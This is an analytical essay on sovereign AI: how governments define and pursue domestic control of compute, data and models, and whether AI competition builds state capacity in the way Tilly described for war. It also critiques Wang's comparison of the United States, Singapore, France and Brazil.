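# Sovereign AI Races and State-Making: How States Pursue Domestic AI Capacity and What It Does to Digital Geopolitics

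## What is sovereign AI, and why do governments want it?

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to develop, run and govern important AI systems under its own control. The phrase spread from late 2023, as dozens of governments began to pay for their own AI computers, language models and training data. Most of the world's advanced AI comes from a few firms in the United States and China, and other countries rent, import or download it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that even those two countries cannot be fully self-sufficient. Sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree, and governments mostly argue about which parts they need to control and which they can safely buy.

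### The layers of an AI system

Engineers call the inputs behind an AI service the AI stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from a common five-layer version: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Data should be a separate layer, since many governments start with it.

The bottom layer is energy. The Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first foreign site of the American company OpenAI's Stargate project, is a one-gigawatt development, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The next layer is chips, specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* put Nvidia's share of commercially available AI chips at about 90 per cent in 2025. Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced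 ones, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). People in the field call the processing power these chips supply "compute".

Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer in Copenhagen, which opened in October 2024, holds 1,528 Nvidia chips. It cost about $100 million, and *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) notes that the Danish state paid only 15 per cent of that; a private foundation paid the rest. The data layer is the text, images and records that models learn from. Sweden drew on Litteraturbanken, a free online library of Swedish literature, for its GPT-SW3 models. Models form the next layer, and the applications people use form the top one. France's Ministry of Economy and Finance has AI agents that search its documents. According to Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for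 Strategic Priorities*, a search that used to take two days now takes two minutes, though Nvidia supplies the platform and has a commercial interest in promoting it.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more likely. Training a big model from scratch takes a great deal of compute in one burst. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text, using a fraction of the compute. Running the model to answer a question, which engineers call inference, also requires chips each time someone uses it.

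Singapore's SEA-LION project has tried both training models from scratch and building on American ones. The government launched it in 2023 with roughly $52 million, citing a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs" (large language models). The first versions, trained from scratch, had 3 to 7 billion parameters and learned from 980 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Chavez puts GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time, at around 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. For the second version, the team took Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on Southeast Asian text. The third, released in November 2024, is built on a Google model. Although the project had set out to develop sovereign capabilities, the move to American models worked rather well on its own terms, since the second version generally beat other open models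 in the region's languages.

Singapore could do this because Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. The alternative is hosted access, where the model stays on the supplier's computers and customers send their questions over the internet. The supplier can then raise the price, alter the model or close the account. Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models could be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". A government that has downloaded a model keeps its copy, although it still needs chips to run it and people to maintain it. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, add that dependence can return later through updates and links to outside services.

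### Where the phrase came from

Governments claimed sovereignty over computers long before they claimed it over AI. China set out a doctrine of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, meaning state control over the internet within its borders. Europeans used "digital sovereignty" more loosely to mean a society's freedom to make its own choices about technology, and pursued it mainly through regulation. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes AI sovereignty as an extension of these claims, with governments' concerns expanding from content and data flows to everything in the AI stack that they have to get from someone else.

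Three older terms are still in use and easy to confuse. Data sovereignty concerns whose law governs personal and government data. Cloud sovereignty concerns where a service runs and who can access it. Digital sovereignty covers a country's control over its information systems as a whole. Storing data within a country, which officials call data residency or localisation, offers only limited protection. The Government of Canada's *Digital Sovereignty*, a policy paper from November 2025, acknowledges that neither a Canadian supplier nor a server in Canada guarantees that data stays beyond the reach of foreign courts. The government keeps full legal control only if it runs a service itself or uses firms that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. Officials also looked for cases of foreign governments seeking Canadian companies' data from their suppliers, and found none on record.

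*From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that the Canadian definition lumps together who can read the data, who administers the system, which legal demands the provider faces, whether the service survives a disruption and who profits. The objection is fair, because encryption helps limit who can read the data and a backup supplier helps keep the service running, but neither keeps any profit in Canada.

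After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments that had been arguing about clouds and data began to argue about models. Taiwan started its own model, TAIDE, in 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took up the phrase "sovereign AI" on an earnings call in November 2023, according to the Inquirer's *Sovereign AI* (2024). In February 2024, Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. He said a leader's first step should be to put the country's language and culture into its own model, and added, "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard."

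Huang had a commercial interest in promoting sovereign AI. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that sovereign projects could bring Nvidia about $200 billion in revenue over the coming years, and The Economist pointed out that governments would also be a useful hedge, since Nvidia's largest customers are developing their own chips. But governments already had the worry behind this demand before Huang gave it a name and suggested what to buy.

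Nvidia later removed the word "sovereign" from its report of the Dubai speech, without explanation. The report was first published as Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI*, and a later version is titled "Every Country Needs AI". Meanwhile, the Trump administration has adopted the language of sovereign AI to offer other countries American technology, according to *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026).

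### Competing definitions

So many people use the term "sovereign AI" for their own ends that it has come to mean several different things. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an explainer by Lee on Nvidia's blog, defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". This definition does not list chips separately, so a country can meet it using imported Nvidia processors.

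Lawyers and regulators tend to care more about legal control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereign AI as the ability to govern important systems in line with national law and the public interest, while keeping enough practical autonomy over data, compute and models. On this view, who has authority over a system's operator matters more than who built the system.

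The Tony Blair Institute prefers to define sovereignty as agency and choice, meaning that a country has real options among suppliers and can change its choice later. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reaches much the same conclusion but warns that governments may feel safer than they are, because vendors keep the stronger bargaining position.

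The American government's definition puts performance first. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates in New Delhi that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", and that no country should wait until it has tried and failed to build everything itself. Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, was there to promote American exports. His argument against waiting is still a serious one, and the Tony Blair Institute also makes it.

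Malaysia shows how far apart these definitions are. The country hosts data centres belonging to Amazon and to China's Alibaba, a policy that Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, reads as a way of preserving an exit. Take one of the Amazon sites, and suppose that it runs on Nvidia chips:

- By the standard of domestic production it mostly fails. The land is Malaysian, but the owner and the chips are American.
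- By the standard of legal control it fails as well, or passes only in part. Malaysian law applies on the site, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data that they store abroad.
- By the standard of choice it counts as sovereign, because Malaysia could move its work to Alibaba.
- By Kratsios's standard it half passes: Malaysians get to use excellent technology, and Amazon owns it.

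Malaysia gains little freedom if it avoids American law only to become subject to Chinese law, but it does gain something to bargain with.

The European Union is trying to write such distinctions into law. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of assurance for public buyers. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, the first level requires infrastructure in the EU, the second demonstrated independence from outside countries, the third European ownership, control and staff, and the fourth transparency and control along the whole supply chain. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt could meet the first level but would fail the third. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*, found that the proposal never defines the word.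 The omission may be less serious than it sounds, because a buyer choosing a level has to decide which kind of control is worth paying for, and a general definition would not settle that.

There is also a disagreement about how the layers add up. Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a weighted sum:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Here $D$, $C$, $M$ and $N$ are a country's capacities in data, compute, models and "norms" (local languages, values and rules), each between 0 and 1, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. The model term gets a bonus when data and compute are both strong, since neither is much use for building models without the other. The weights represent a government's priorities, so two countries with the same capacities can get different scores. Because the score is a sum, strength in one capacity can make up for weakness in another.

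*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as more like a chain, in which losing control of any layer limits what a state can do at every layer above it, however sound those are. The paper also separates legal sovereignty (ownership, jurisdiction, access) from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what the machines are doing and act on it. The chain is the better guide for a hospital system that has to keep running through a crisis, because one missing part stops everything, but the sum is good enough for a ministry that wants a chatbot with good Thai.

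### What governments want from it

Four motives recur in the strategies that governments have published, and they call for different layers of the stack.

Security work requires the strictest national control, but only over a small part of the AI system. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the British government promised to innovate "at a wartime pace" and treated advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence. Yet its AI action plan sorts compute into three tiers: what the state owns or allocates, what private firms own in Britain, and what Britain can use through partners abroad. Chatham House considers a fully homegrown supply unrealistic for Britain on economic and practical grounds. Secret work needs data and a data centre that are under the state's own law and handled by staff it has vetted, so a defence ministry can accept foreign chips more easily than foreign administrators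 with access to its systems.

The economic growth argument is broader but weaker. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to "ensure that Canada stays competitive". The strategy funds public supercomputers and helps users get access to compute. Small firms and university laboratories do struggle to get time on the best machines; the head of the company that runs Gefion says they are "always at the back of the line". But The Economist says the big American clouds could probably serve them more efficiently, and the Tony Blair Institute expects most countries to gain far more from using AI widely than from training frontier models, the most capable at any given time. If growth is the aim, public money is best spent on AI applications, with enough compute to support them and keep researchers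 from leaving.

Language and culture are the cheapest motive for governments to satisfy. The EU's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025 promotes cultural diversity, and European projects have focused on open multilingual models. Meeting this goal requires work on data and models, and fine-tuning an existing model is often enough. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, which it built on Meta's Llama. Another Taiwanese model illustrates why the data matters. Researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version in 2023. When someone asked it "What is National Day?", it answered 1 October, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to hallucinate; Chavez thinks training text from China probably made the problem worse. Governments can also use local values as a cover for control. Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist"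 values, and Taiwan built TAIDE partly to counter such chatbots.

Autonomy, the wish not to depend on anyone else's goodwill, is the only one of the four motives that extends to chips. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". The EU's proposed cloud act is the clearest official statement of this motive. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) identifies two weaknesses the Commission wants to fix: too few data centres, and reliance on a handful of cloud companies from outside the EU. European providers had about 29 per cent of their home market in 2017, and their share has fallen since. The act therefore addresses the cloud layer, and the Commission proposed a revised Chips Act alongside it. South Korea's stated aims go further. It announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist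 wants "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part controlled by a foreign company or government.

These aims can conflict. A strict rule that data must stay in the country gives regulators more authority, but Stanford HAI warns that it can also hold back innovation, cut researchers off from partners abroad and create new security weaknesses. Better public services are missing from the list of four, but Chatham House counts them as a separate motive, strongest in South and Southeast Asia, where governments want AI to improve healthcare, welfare and the civil service. All five priority areas in Indonesia's latest strategy are in the public sector, including bureaucratic reform.

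## How could competition over AI build states?

To run its own AI, a government has to find money, electricity, chips and skilled staff, and it usually has to set up new offices to manage them. Some scholars think this work changes the state itself. In *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, Wang (2025), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argues that competition over sovereign AI is pushing countries into a new phase of state-making, meaning the growth of a state's power to raise resources, enforce decisions, deliver services and gather information. Wang adapts a much older argument about war, and most doubts about the theory concern what the adaptation leaves out.

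### How war built European states

The older argument comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares the rulers of early modern Europe to gangsters running a protection racket, who create a threat and then charge people for relief from it. These rulers wanted to beat their rivals, and what they did to win unintentionally built the modern state.

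A lord who wins enough wars to dominate a territory needs soldiers, weapons, food and transport to hold it. The lord gets these, or the money to buy them, from the people who live there. Collecting from them regularly takes tax collectors, account keepers, courts and police. The lord must also defeat or buy off local magnates who have their own armed men. The lord ends up with an administration as well as an army, and can pay for a bigger war.

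The administration also outlasts the war. Taxes and spending that jump during a war rarely fall back to their old level, which economists call a ratchet effect. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income. Borrowing had a similar effect. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, which began a long series of bonds backed by the city's revenues. By 1715 the French debt had reached about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of royal income.

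Wars that were harder to pay for left larger administrations behind. Prussia had a small population and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours, so it built an immense bureaucracy. Holland raised high taxes with a surprisingly small fiscal staff because it had a rich commercial economy, and trade is easier to tax than land. Tilly doubted that better cannon created the large European state, because effective artillery arrived too late. But different kinds of army and fortress cost very different amounts, and rulers had to raise the money.

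Ordinary people also resisted, sometimes hard enough to win concessions from rulers, including guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. In Tilly's account, the same process therefore strengthened the state and placed some limits on it.

### Two kinds of state power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. A ruler can have great despotic power and still be unable to collect a tax in the next valley.

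Mann, also a sociologist, illustrates the difference with an imaginary "Red Queen", who can have anyone beheaded if they are within reach. Many historical emperors were in her position. By contrast, leaders of modern democracies cannot kill or expropriate opponents at will, but their governments can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. High despotic power may even hinder infrastructural power. Mann thinks that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did.

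Infrastructural power rests on techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights and measures, and fast communication. None of these belongs to the state by nature. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses developed writing to record who owned what and who owed what, and for a long time it helped officials run empires. Once people had an alphabet and parchment, traders and village priests took up writing too, and their power came to rival that of the empires. States have also borrowed techniques, as the Soviet state did when it adopted accounting and surveillance methods that capitalist firms had pioneered.

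AI looks like another such technique, and private firms developed most of it. If Mann is right, a government that gets ahead in using AI should not expect to keep the advantage to itself. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* adds that infrastructural power is reciprocal, since firms and civil society groups can use the same channels to contest what the state does. It also warns that this power can serve despotic ends in wartime.

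### From rivalry to capacity

Wang takes the idea of competitive pressure from Tilly and the idea of infrastructural power from Mann, and puts them together in a sequence.

The process begins when political leaders and senior officials come to see other countries' progress in AI as a serious threat or opportunity for their country's security, its economy or their own hold on power. The sharper and more stable this perception, the more strongly they agree that the state should act. Under the theory, this perception doesn't have to be accurate, so a government that has badly overestimated its rivals will build just as much as one that has judged them correctly.

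Next, the technology determines what the government builds. Generative AI is extremely expensive, the competition is intense, and the effects on society are hard to predict. A government that wants to compete therefore needs ways to gather capital and data, get firms and ministries to follow its plans, supply shared facilities, and track developments. Wang calls these needs "functional demands". Wang also thinks AI policy often proceeds in a "state of exception", in which leaders set aside ordinary institutional routines to move faster.

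State capacity then grows, which in the last step feeds back into the perception of rivalry. Wang gives two reasons. Better infrastructure makes government decisions more efficient and precise, which is supposed to reinforce the elites' sense of competition. The rebuilt institutions are also predisposed towards policies that favour competing.

The feedback step is the weakest part of the sequence, because it isn't obvious why a more efficient ministry would make anyone more worried about China. The feedback more plausibly works through the people in the new institutions. An agency founded to win an AI race depends on the race for its budget, and its staff write the reports on foreign progress that leaders read. *Technology as Statecraft* (Hu, Zhang and Galligan, 2025), the editorial to the journal issue in which Wang's article appeared, suggests another mechanism. It warns that talk of a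 "race" brings security thinking into matters that governments used to treat as innovation or welfare, and influences investment and oversight. But the feedback could also work in the opposite direction, because a government with better information may discover that it has less to fear than it thought.

The framework also has to explain why countries do similar things for different reasons. Their goals depend partly on their international position. Wang expects the strongest reactions from a dominant power with a clear challenger and from small states that are exposed to changes in the international system. The United States wants to stay ahead of everyone, while Singapore wants to be the technological centre of its region. Goals also depend on what a country already has. A government with large AI firms can help them expand abroad and hold back their rivals, whereas one without them has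 to bargain with foreign firms for investment and technology. Even the stronger governments work through companies, because state infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms (Stokols and Kollar, 2025, *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*).

States with different aims for AI come to use similar methods because they need the same resources. A computing cluster requires capital, electricity and engineers, whether the goal is global dominance or a chatbot that works well in Portuguese.

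Wang's rule about which states feel the pressure is rather loose, since it predicts a strong response from both the largest state and some of the smallest. It does at least make one awkward prediction, that a sizeable country in a peaceful region should do less than its resources allow.

### Capacity for AI and capacity from AI

Wang divides state capacity into four kinds. The table defines each kind and gives an example of something a government has built to develop AI. The last column shows what a government might gain by using AI in its own work. The first three examples in that column come from Hu and colleagues, and the fourth is the French finance ministry's document search, described in the previous section.

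| Capacity | What it means | Built for AI | Gained by using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Authority to direct firms, agencies and society by non-market means | American export controls on advanced chips | Predictive policing |
| Extractive | Ability to mobilise capital, data and other resources from society | Brazil's plan to pool public and private AI funding | AI-assisted taxation |
| Delivery | Ability to coordinate the groups involved and provide public goods | France's Jean Zay supercomputer | AI-assisted welfare systems |
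| Informational | Ability to collect and analyse data for policy decisions | INESIA, a French institute that evaluates AI models | AI agents that search a ministry's documents |

Wang uses "coercion" mostly to mean industrial policy, such as telling a chipmaker where it may not sell, rather than the use of police and soldiers. "Extraction" includes private investment that a government has encouraged, as well as taxes.

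The difference between the last two columns matters more. A country can have either without the other. It could rent an American model for its tax office and collect much more revenue without building any AI capacity of its own. Or it could help pay for a huge data centre that mainly serves foreign customers while its tax inspectors still use paper files.

Wang's definitions are mainly about capacity for AI, but Hu and colleagues' summary of the same article uses examples from policing, tax and welfare, which are all cases of capacity from AI. Confusing the two is easy, and it makes the argument look stronger than it is. The tax offices in Tilly's story mattered so much because they served many purposes. A ruler who had learned to collect money for cannon could later collect it for roads or schools. An institute that tests language models has a narrower use. It might help other parts of the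 government choose better software, but that would need evidence.

Wang's feedback step assumes that infrastructure for AI competition will also make government in general more effective. That is quite likely where officials run their own services on the new computers, but much less likely where the computers serve research laboratories and start-ups.

### Does the theory work outside Europe, and without war?

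Tilly's 1985 essay draws on a few centuries of European history. He wrote that it contains "no evidence worthy of the name" and warned against using Europe's past to predict the future of poorer countries. Wang cites later critics, including Centeno and Herbst, who think the theory fits badly outside Europe, and Spruyt and Sharma, who think it exaggerates the role of war and neglects other causes of state formation.

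Wang answers by dropping the claim about war and keeping a broader assumption, which Wang finds in both Tilly and later theorists. It holds that lasting outside pressure, whether military, economic or technological, creates a need for capacity at home, and that meeting this need reshapes the state. On this view, AI competition is a new case of the same mechanism, whether or not it resembles the Thirty Years' War.

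This is a reasonable reply to both criticisms. If war is only one form of pressure, a theory of pressure can allow for states that formed in other ways. But Tilly also explained why pressure produced a tax office and a police force. Rulers needed soldiers, soldiers cost money, and people would not hand over money unless forced. The broader claim that pressure creates a need for capacity leaves out these steps. Governments under pressure often fail to get what they need, so the broader theory has to supply other steps between pressure and capacity, and two of Tilly's are hard to replace.

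### When no state disappears

In Tilly's Europe, a state that neglected war was likely to disappear. Fewer states generally came out of each large war than had gone into it. The average state became stronger both because governments improved and because stronger neighbours swallowed the weak ones.

Since 1945 a strong international norm has protected borders against conquest. In *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors*, Atzili argues that territorial competition once helped strong states develop, and that fixed borders have allowed weak ones to survive. Atzili's earlier dissertation compared Brandenburg-Prussia and Argentina, which formed while borders could still move, with Lebanon and Congo, which became independent under the norm. It found that fixed borders tend to keep weak states weak. Van Evera (2012), introducing a roundtable on the book, wrote more harshly that states that others would once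 have conquered now live on and "fester". The Argentine case also suggests that Tilly's mechanism could operate outside Europe, and that its limits may depend as much on the period as on the continent.

Competition over AI does not eliminate states. A country that fails to build a good model will still have a seat at the United Nations next year, and it can still buy cloud services from an American or Chinese company. Competition can therefore build states only by pushing governments to improve, which they can do by copying their rivals. Tilly quotes the political scientist George Modelski on Peter the Great, who rebuilt Russia on Dutch examples. A badly copied army in seventeenth-century Europe could lose the next war, but a badly copied AI strategy does a state little harm, so governments have less reason to copy well. Critics of Brazil's 2021 AI strategy, whom Wang cites, called it a passive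 imitation of global trends that lacked the instruments to carry it out.

A government that falls behind in AI can lose investment, skilled workers or bargaining power. These losses happen slowly, and officials can easily blame them on something else. Competition over AI should therefore produce less state-building than the threat of invasion did, and probably more agencies that exist mainly on paper.

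### Who pays, and what they get for it

War was expensive enough to force rulers to tax, but sovereign AI mostly isn't. Brazil's 2024 plan totals R$23 billion (about $4 billion) from public and private sources, or about 0.2 per cent of the country's roughly $2 trillion annual output. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the main American programme to subsidise semiconductor factories, set aside $52.7 billion for chips, also about 0.2 per cent of annual American output. Britain, by comparison, raised taxes by 9 per cent of national income to fight Napoleon. Tilly's rule is that costlier activities leave more organisation behind, so AI programmes on this scale should leave rather little.

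The largest sums come from investors. Wang counts Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, as evidence of extractive capacity, calling it state-led but executed by companies. Its partners are OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The merchants who lent to Francis I expected repayment from public revenues, so their loans gave the king a reason to collect more. Stargate's investors, by contrast, expect repayment from people who pay to use AI, which requires no change in American tax collection. The project fits Wang's definition of extractive capacity, which covers any ability to mobilise capital from society, and Wang notes that direct extraction by the American government remains limited. But a measure that includes Stargate partly reflects the wealth of a country's investors and, in this case, of investors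 in Abu Dhabi.

Public spending on AI builds some administrative capacity. The CHIPS Act created an office that checks whether companies meet the conditions of their subsidies and can take the money back if they don't. Officials can learn a useful skill by doing this work, but it is a skill in spending money, which governments have generally found easier than raising it.

Taxation also led rulers to bargain with their citizens. A ruler who pays for data centres from a sovereign wealth fund doesn't need anyone's consent to a new tax, so nobody can demand an assembly in return. Tilly saw something similar in twentieth-century states that got their weapons and military training from a superpower. Their armies grew strong without the long struggles over taxes and conscription that had forced European rulers to accept limits, and some of those armies took over the government. Data centres can't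 seize power as an army can, but a government that buys surveillance systems from abroad with oil money gains power over its people without having to concede anything to them.

People still have some things that an AI programme needs. They can object to the use of their medical records, or to a data centre that competes with them for electricity. If enough people objected, governments might have to offer stronger privacy laws or cheaper electricity in exchange, which would be the nearest equivalent to the concessions Tilly described. Governments can also consult people, as Brazil did through six workshops and thirty bilateral meetings for its 2024 plan, but taking part in a workshop gives people much less leverage than refusing to pay a tax.

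### Economic statecraft, a rival account

In *Reviving Economic Statecraft for National Security* (American Affairs, 2024), the political economist Linda Weiss starts from the same kind of pressure but draws a different conclusion. Economic statecraft usually means using trade, aid or sanctions to change a foreign government's behaviour. Weiss extends the term to what a government does at home to get ahead of a strategic rival in technology, or at least to avoid depending on one. Her model is the United States after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, when defence agencies worked with private firms to produce many new technologies.

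This statecraft currently combines proactive subsidies and tax credits, which bring chip production to the United States, with pre-emptive measures that stop technology from reaching the rival. In October 2022, for example, the American government blocked Chinese access to advanced AI chips made with American inputs and barred its citizens from helping Chinese firms develop or make such chips.

Weiss thinks these tools resemble industrial policy but differ in motive. Industrial policy aims to make an economy more competitive. The CHIPS Act took two years to pass, and its Republican opponents dropped their opposition only after a closed-door briefing on national security. Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm lobbied against restrictions on sales to China, which suggests that the policy as a whole was not designed to benefit American business. Weiss developed the idea partly with Elizabeth Thurbon, and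 their *Economic statecraft at the frontier* applies it to South Korea's drive for intelligent robots. Weiss and Thurbon also distinguish a "geo-political" logic, which seeks superior technology for military advantage, from a "geo-economic" one, which seeks technological autonomy to compete commercially.

Wang treats economic statecraft as the part of the state-making theory that turns a perceived threat into a concrete programme. In Wang's account, rivalry produces state capacity. The American Affairs essay holds instead that economic statecraft "presupposes a state that can respond effectively", so capacity must already exist, and rivalry determines what the government does with it. Singapore's vigorous response fits this view at least as well as Wang's, because the city-state had spent years digitalising its government before the race began. Weak states that feel seriously threatened would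 provide a test, since Wang would expect them to grow stronger and Weiss would expect most of them to produce strategies they can't carry out.

The Cold War record supports Wang on one point, that rivalry can build capacity without war or elimination. The Soviet threat built up American technological capacity even though the two countries never fought directly and neither conquered the other. But that capacity did not last as Tilly's tax offices had. Weiss writes that the American innovation system lost its focus after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that insiders repeatedly warned during the 2000s that the country's technological lead was eroding. By 2022 the government had to create a new office to subsidise chip factories, and Weiss complains that it still has no permanent unit combining security and economic expertise. An AI agency funded because of fear of a rival could weaken in the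 same way when that fear subsides.

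## Does the comparative evidence show states growing stronger?

Wang's study of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, the main comparative evidence for the state-making theory, concluded that competition over AI had strengthened all four states. The four governments came to describe AI as a contest and announced similar kinds of measures. It is much less clear whether rivalry caused those measures, or whether they made the states stronger.

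### Four countries, sixteen ratings

Wang collected speeches, laws and plans that each country's leaders, legislature and ministries had issued since 2017. Wang used them to trace how the country's elites saw AI competition over time and which policies and institutions followed, then rated the country on the four kinds of capacity described in the previous section.

| Country | Money credited | Coercive | Extractive | Delivery | Informational |
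|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $500 billion | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| Singapore | About $10 billion (a target) | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| France | Over €10 billion | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Brazil | About $4 billion | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

American leaders had the clearest rival. The government has officially called China a "strategic competitor" since 2017, and in 2024 a congressional commission urged AI investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Commerce Department's limits on chip exports account for much of the coercive rating. For delivery, Wang points to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research and set up seven new AI research institutes and a pilot scheme that gives researchers time on shared computers. Many advisory bodies around the White House supply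 the information.

Singapore's leaders spoke of survival, and Wang quotes the prime minister's office describing the country as "a tiny little island with no natural resources". The government published AI strategies in 2019 and 2023, and the second made AI leadership a national goal. Its institutions include a National AI Office and AI Verify, a scheme for testing whether AI systems meet governance standards.

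France worried about dependence, and an official report in 2018 warned that American and Chinese dominance could make the country "a data colony". But Wang finds that French leaders never named a specific competitor and opposed a rather vague "technological hegemony". The 2021 strategy came with €2.22 billion, including private co-financing, and a government commission proposed a €10 billion fund in 2024. France got only a "moderate" rating for delivery because its network of AI research institutes has a time limit and it has no permanent institutions devoted to AI.

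Brazil has no serious rival in its region and started late. Its 2021 strategy treated AI mainly as a way to improve services and raise growth. Its 2024 plan was the first official document to connect AI with national sovereignty, and it described the spread of AI strategies as "a race for dominance with geopolitical implications". The plan also created an AI observatory and a national centre for algorithmic transparency, for which Brazil received its only "strong" rating.

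The overall order of the ratings is the United States, Singapore, France, Brazil. This is also roughly the order of the pressure Wang describes, and it is the study's best evidence for the theory.

### What the comparison cannot show

Wang chose the cases using John Stuart Mill's method of agreement. A researcher takes cases that share an outcome but differ in most other respects, and looks for something else they have in common. If several diners fall ill after different meals that all included oysters, it is reasonable to suspect the oysters, though it would help to know how many other people ate them and stayed well.

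All four countries in Wang's study felt threatened. Wang chose them because they "demonstrate enhanced state capacity", so none of them could have shown rivalry without growth. A government that felt threatened and built nothing would count against the theory, and so would one that built a great deal without feeling threatened. Weiss's account, from the previous section, suggests looking for the first kind of government among weak states, but Wang's sample doesn't include a weak state under serious pressure.

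Brazil gives weak support to the geopolitical explanation, since it felt less pressure and got lower ratings. But it is also the poorest of the four countries, and Wang mentions its low research spending, weak cybersecurity and deep digital inequality. Any of these could explain its ratings without geopolitical pressure. The other three countries, which Wang rates highest, were also the best equipped for AI. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues report in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* that the United States scored 84.8 out of 100 on the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, which covers areas such as skills, data and infrastructure. Singapore scored 82.0 and France 76.1, while Brazil was outside the top ten. The index dates from the middle of the period Wang studies, however, so we can't tell from it whether the three were already well equipped when that period began.

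Wang calls Singapore a "least-likely case", social scientists' term for a case where a theory is most likely to fail, so that success there is stronger evidence than usual. Older theories of small states may well have predicted that Singapore would stay out of the race. But Wang's theory predicts that small, exposed states will react strongly, so Singapore's success is not unusually strong evidence for that theory.

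The ratings also lack a 2017 baseline, so they show how strong each capacity is but not whether it has grown, which is what the theory is about. Some of the institutions predate ChatGPT, which supposedly prompted them. Singapore's National AI Office dates from 2019, and the American National AI Initiative Office comes from an act of 2020. Both may well be responses to earlier competition over AI.

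Official documents supply most of Wang's evidence for both the cause and the effect. Wang says the ratings also consider whether new institutions are operating, but the case studies mostly describe launches. Brazil's 2024 plan, for example, is the source for the claim that Brazilian leaders now see a race, and also for the money and the new centres. A minister asking for R$23 billion has a reason to mention a race. Rivalry and capacity will therefore tend to rise together in these documents even if officials talk about rivalry only to get the budget approved. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review that compares the United States, China and France, avoids part of this problem by separating formal arrangements from documented operation. Tran treats an announcement as evidence that a body has a mandate, and only an evaluation of its work as evidence that it does anything.

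Informational capacity fits the theory worst. All four countries score "strong", although Brazil faced little pressure and the United States a great deal. Wang explains that gathering information takes fewer resources than building the other capacities, and that it suits Brazil's fragmented politics. This is plausible, but it means that resource requirements and domestic politics explain these scores better than rivalry does. France's score is also hard to reconcile with Wang's own statements that a lack of dedicated institutions constrains the country's informational capacity and that the effect of its public consultations on government decisions "remains unclear".

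China is missing from the comparison, even though American officials name it as the rival. A practical reason to leave it out is that English-language evidence on Chinese financing and implementation is patchy, as Tran found. Including China would have shown whether pressure works in both directions, but it would not have fixed the selection problem, because China also has both a rival and a large AI programme.

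### Stargate and the other large numbers

The American rating for extraction depends heavily on the Stargate data-centre project, which Wang's comparison table describes as "government-backed, policy-committed financing". President Trump announced the plan at the White House in January 2025, but investors might have paid for many of the same buildings without a president's support. Counting Stargate as state capacity would require knowing how much of the investment resulted from government action.

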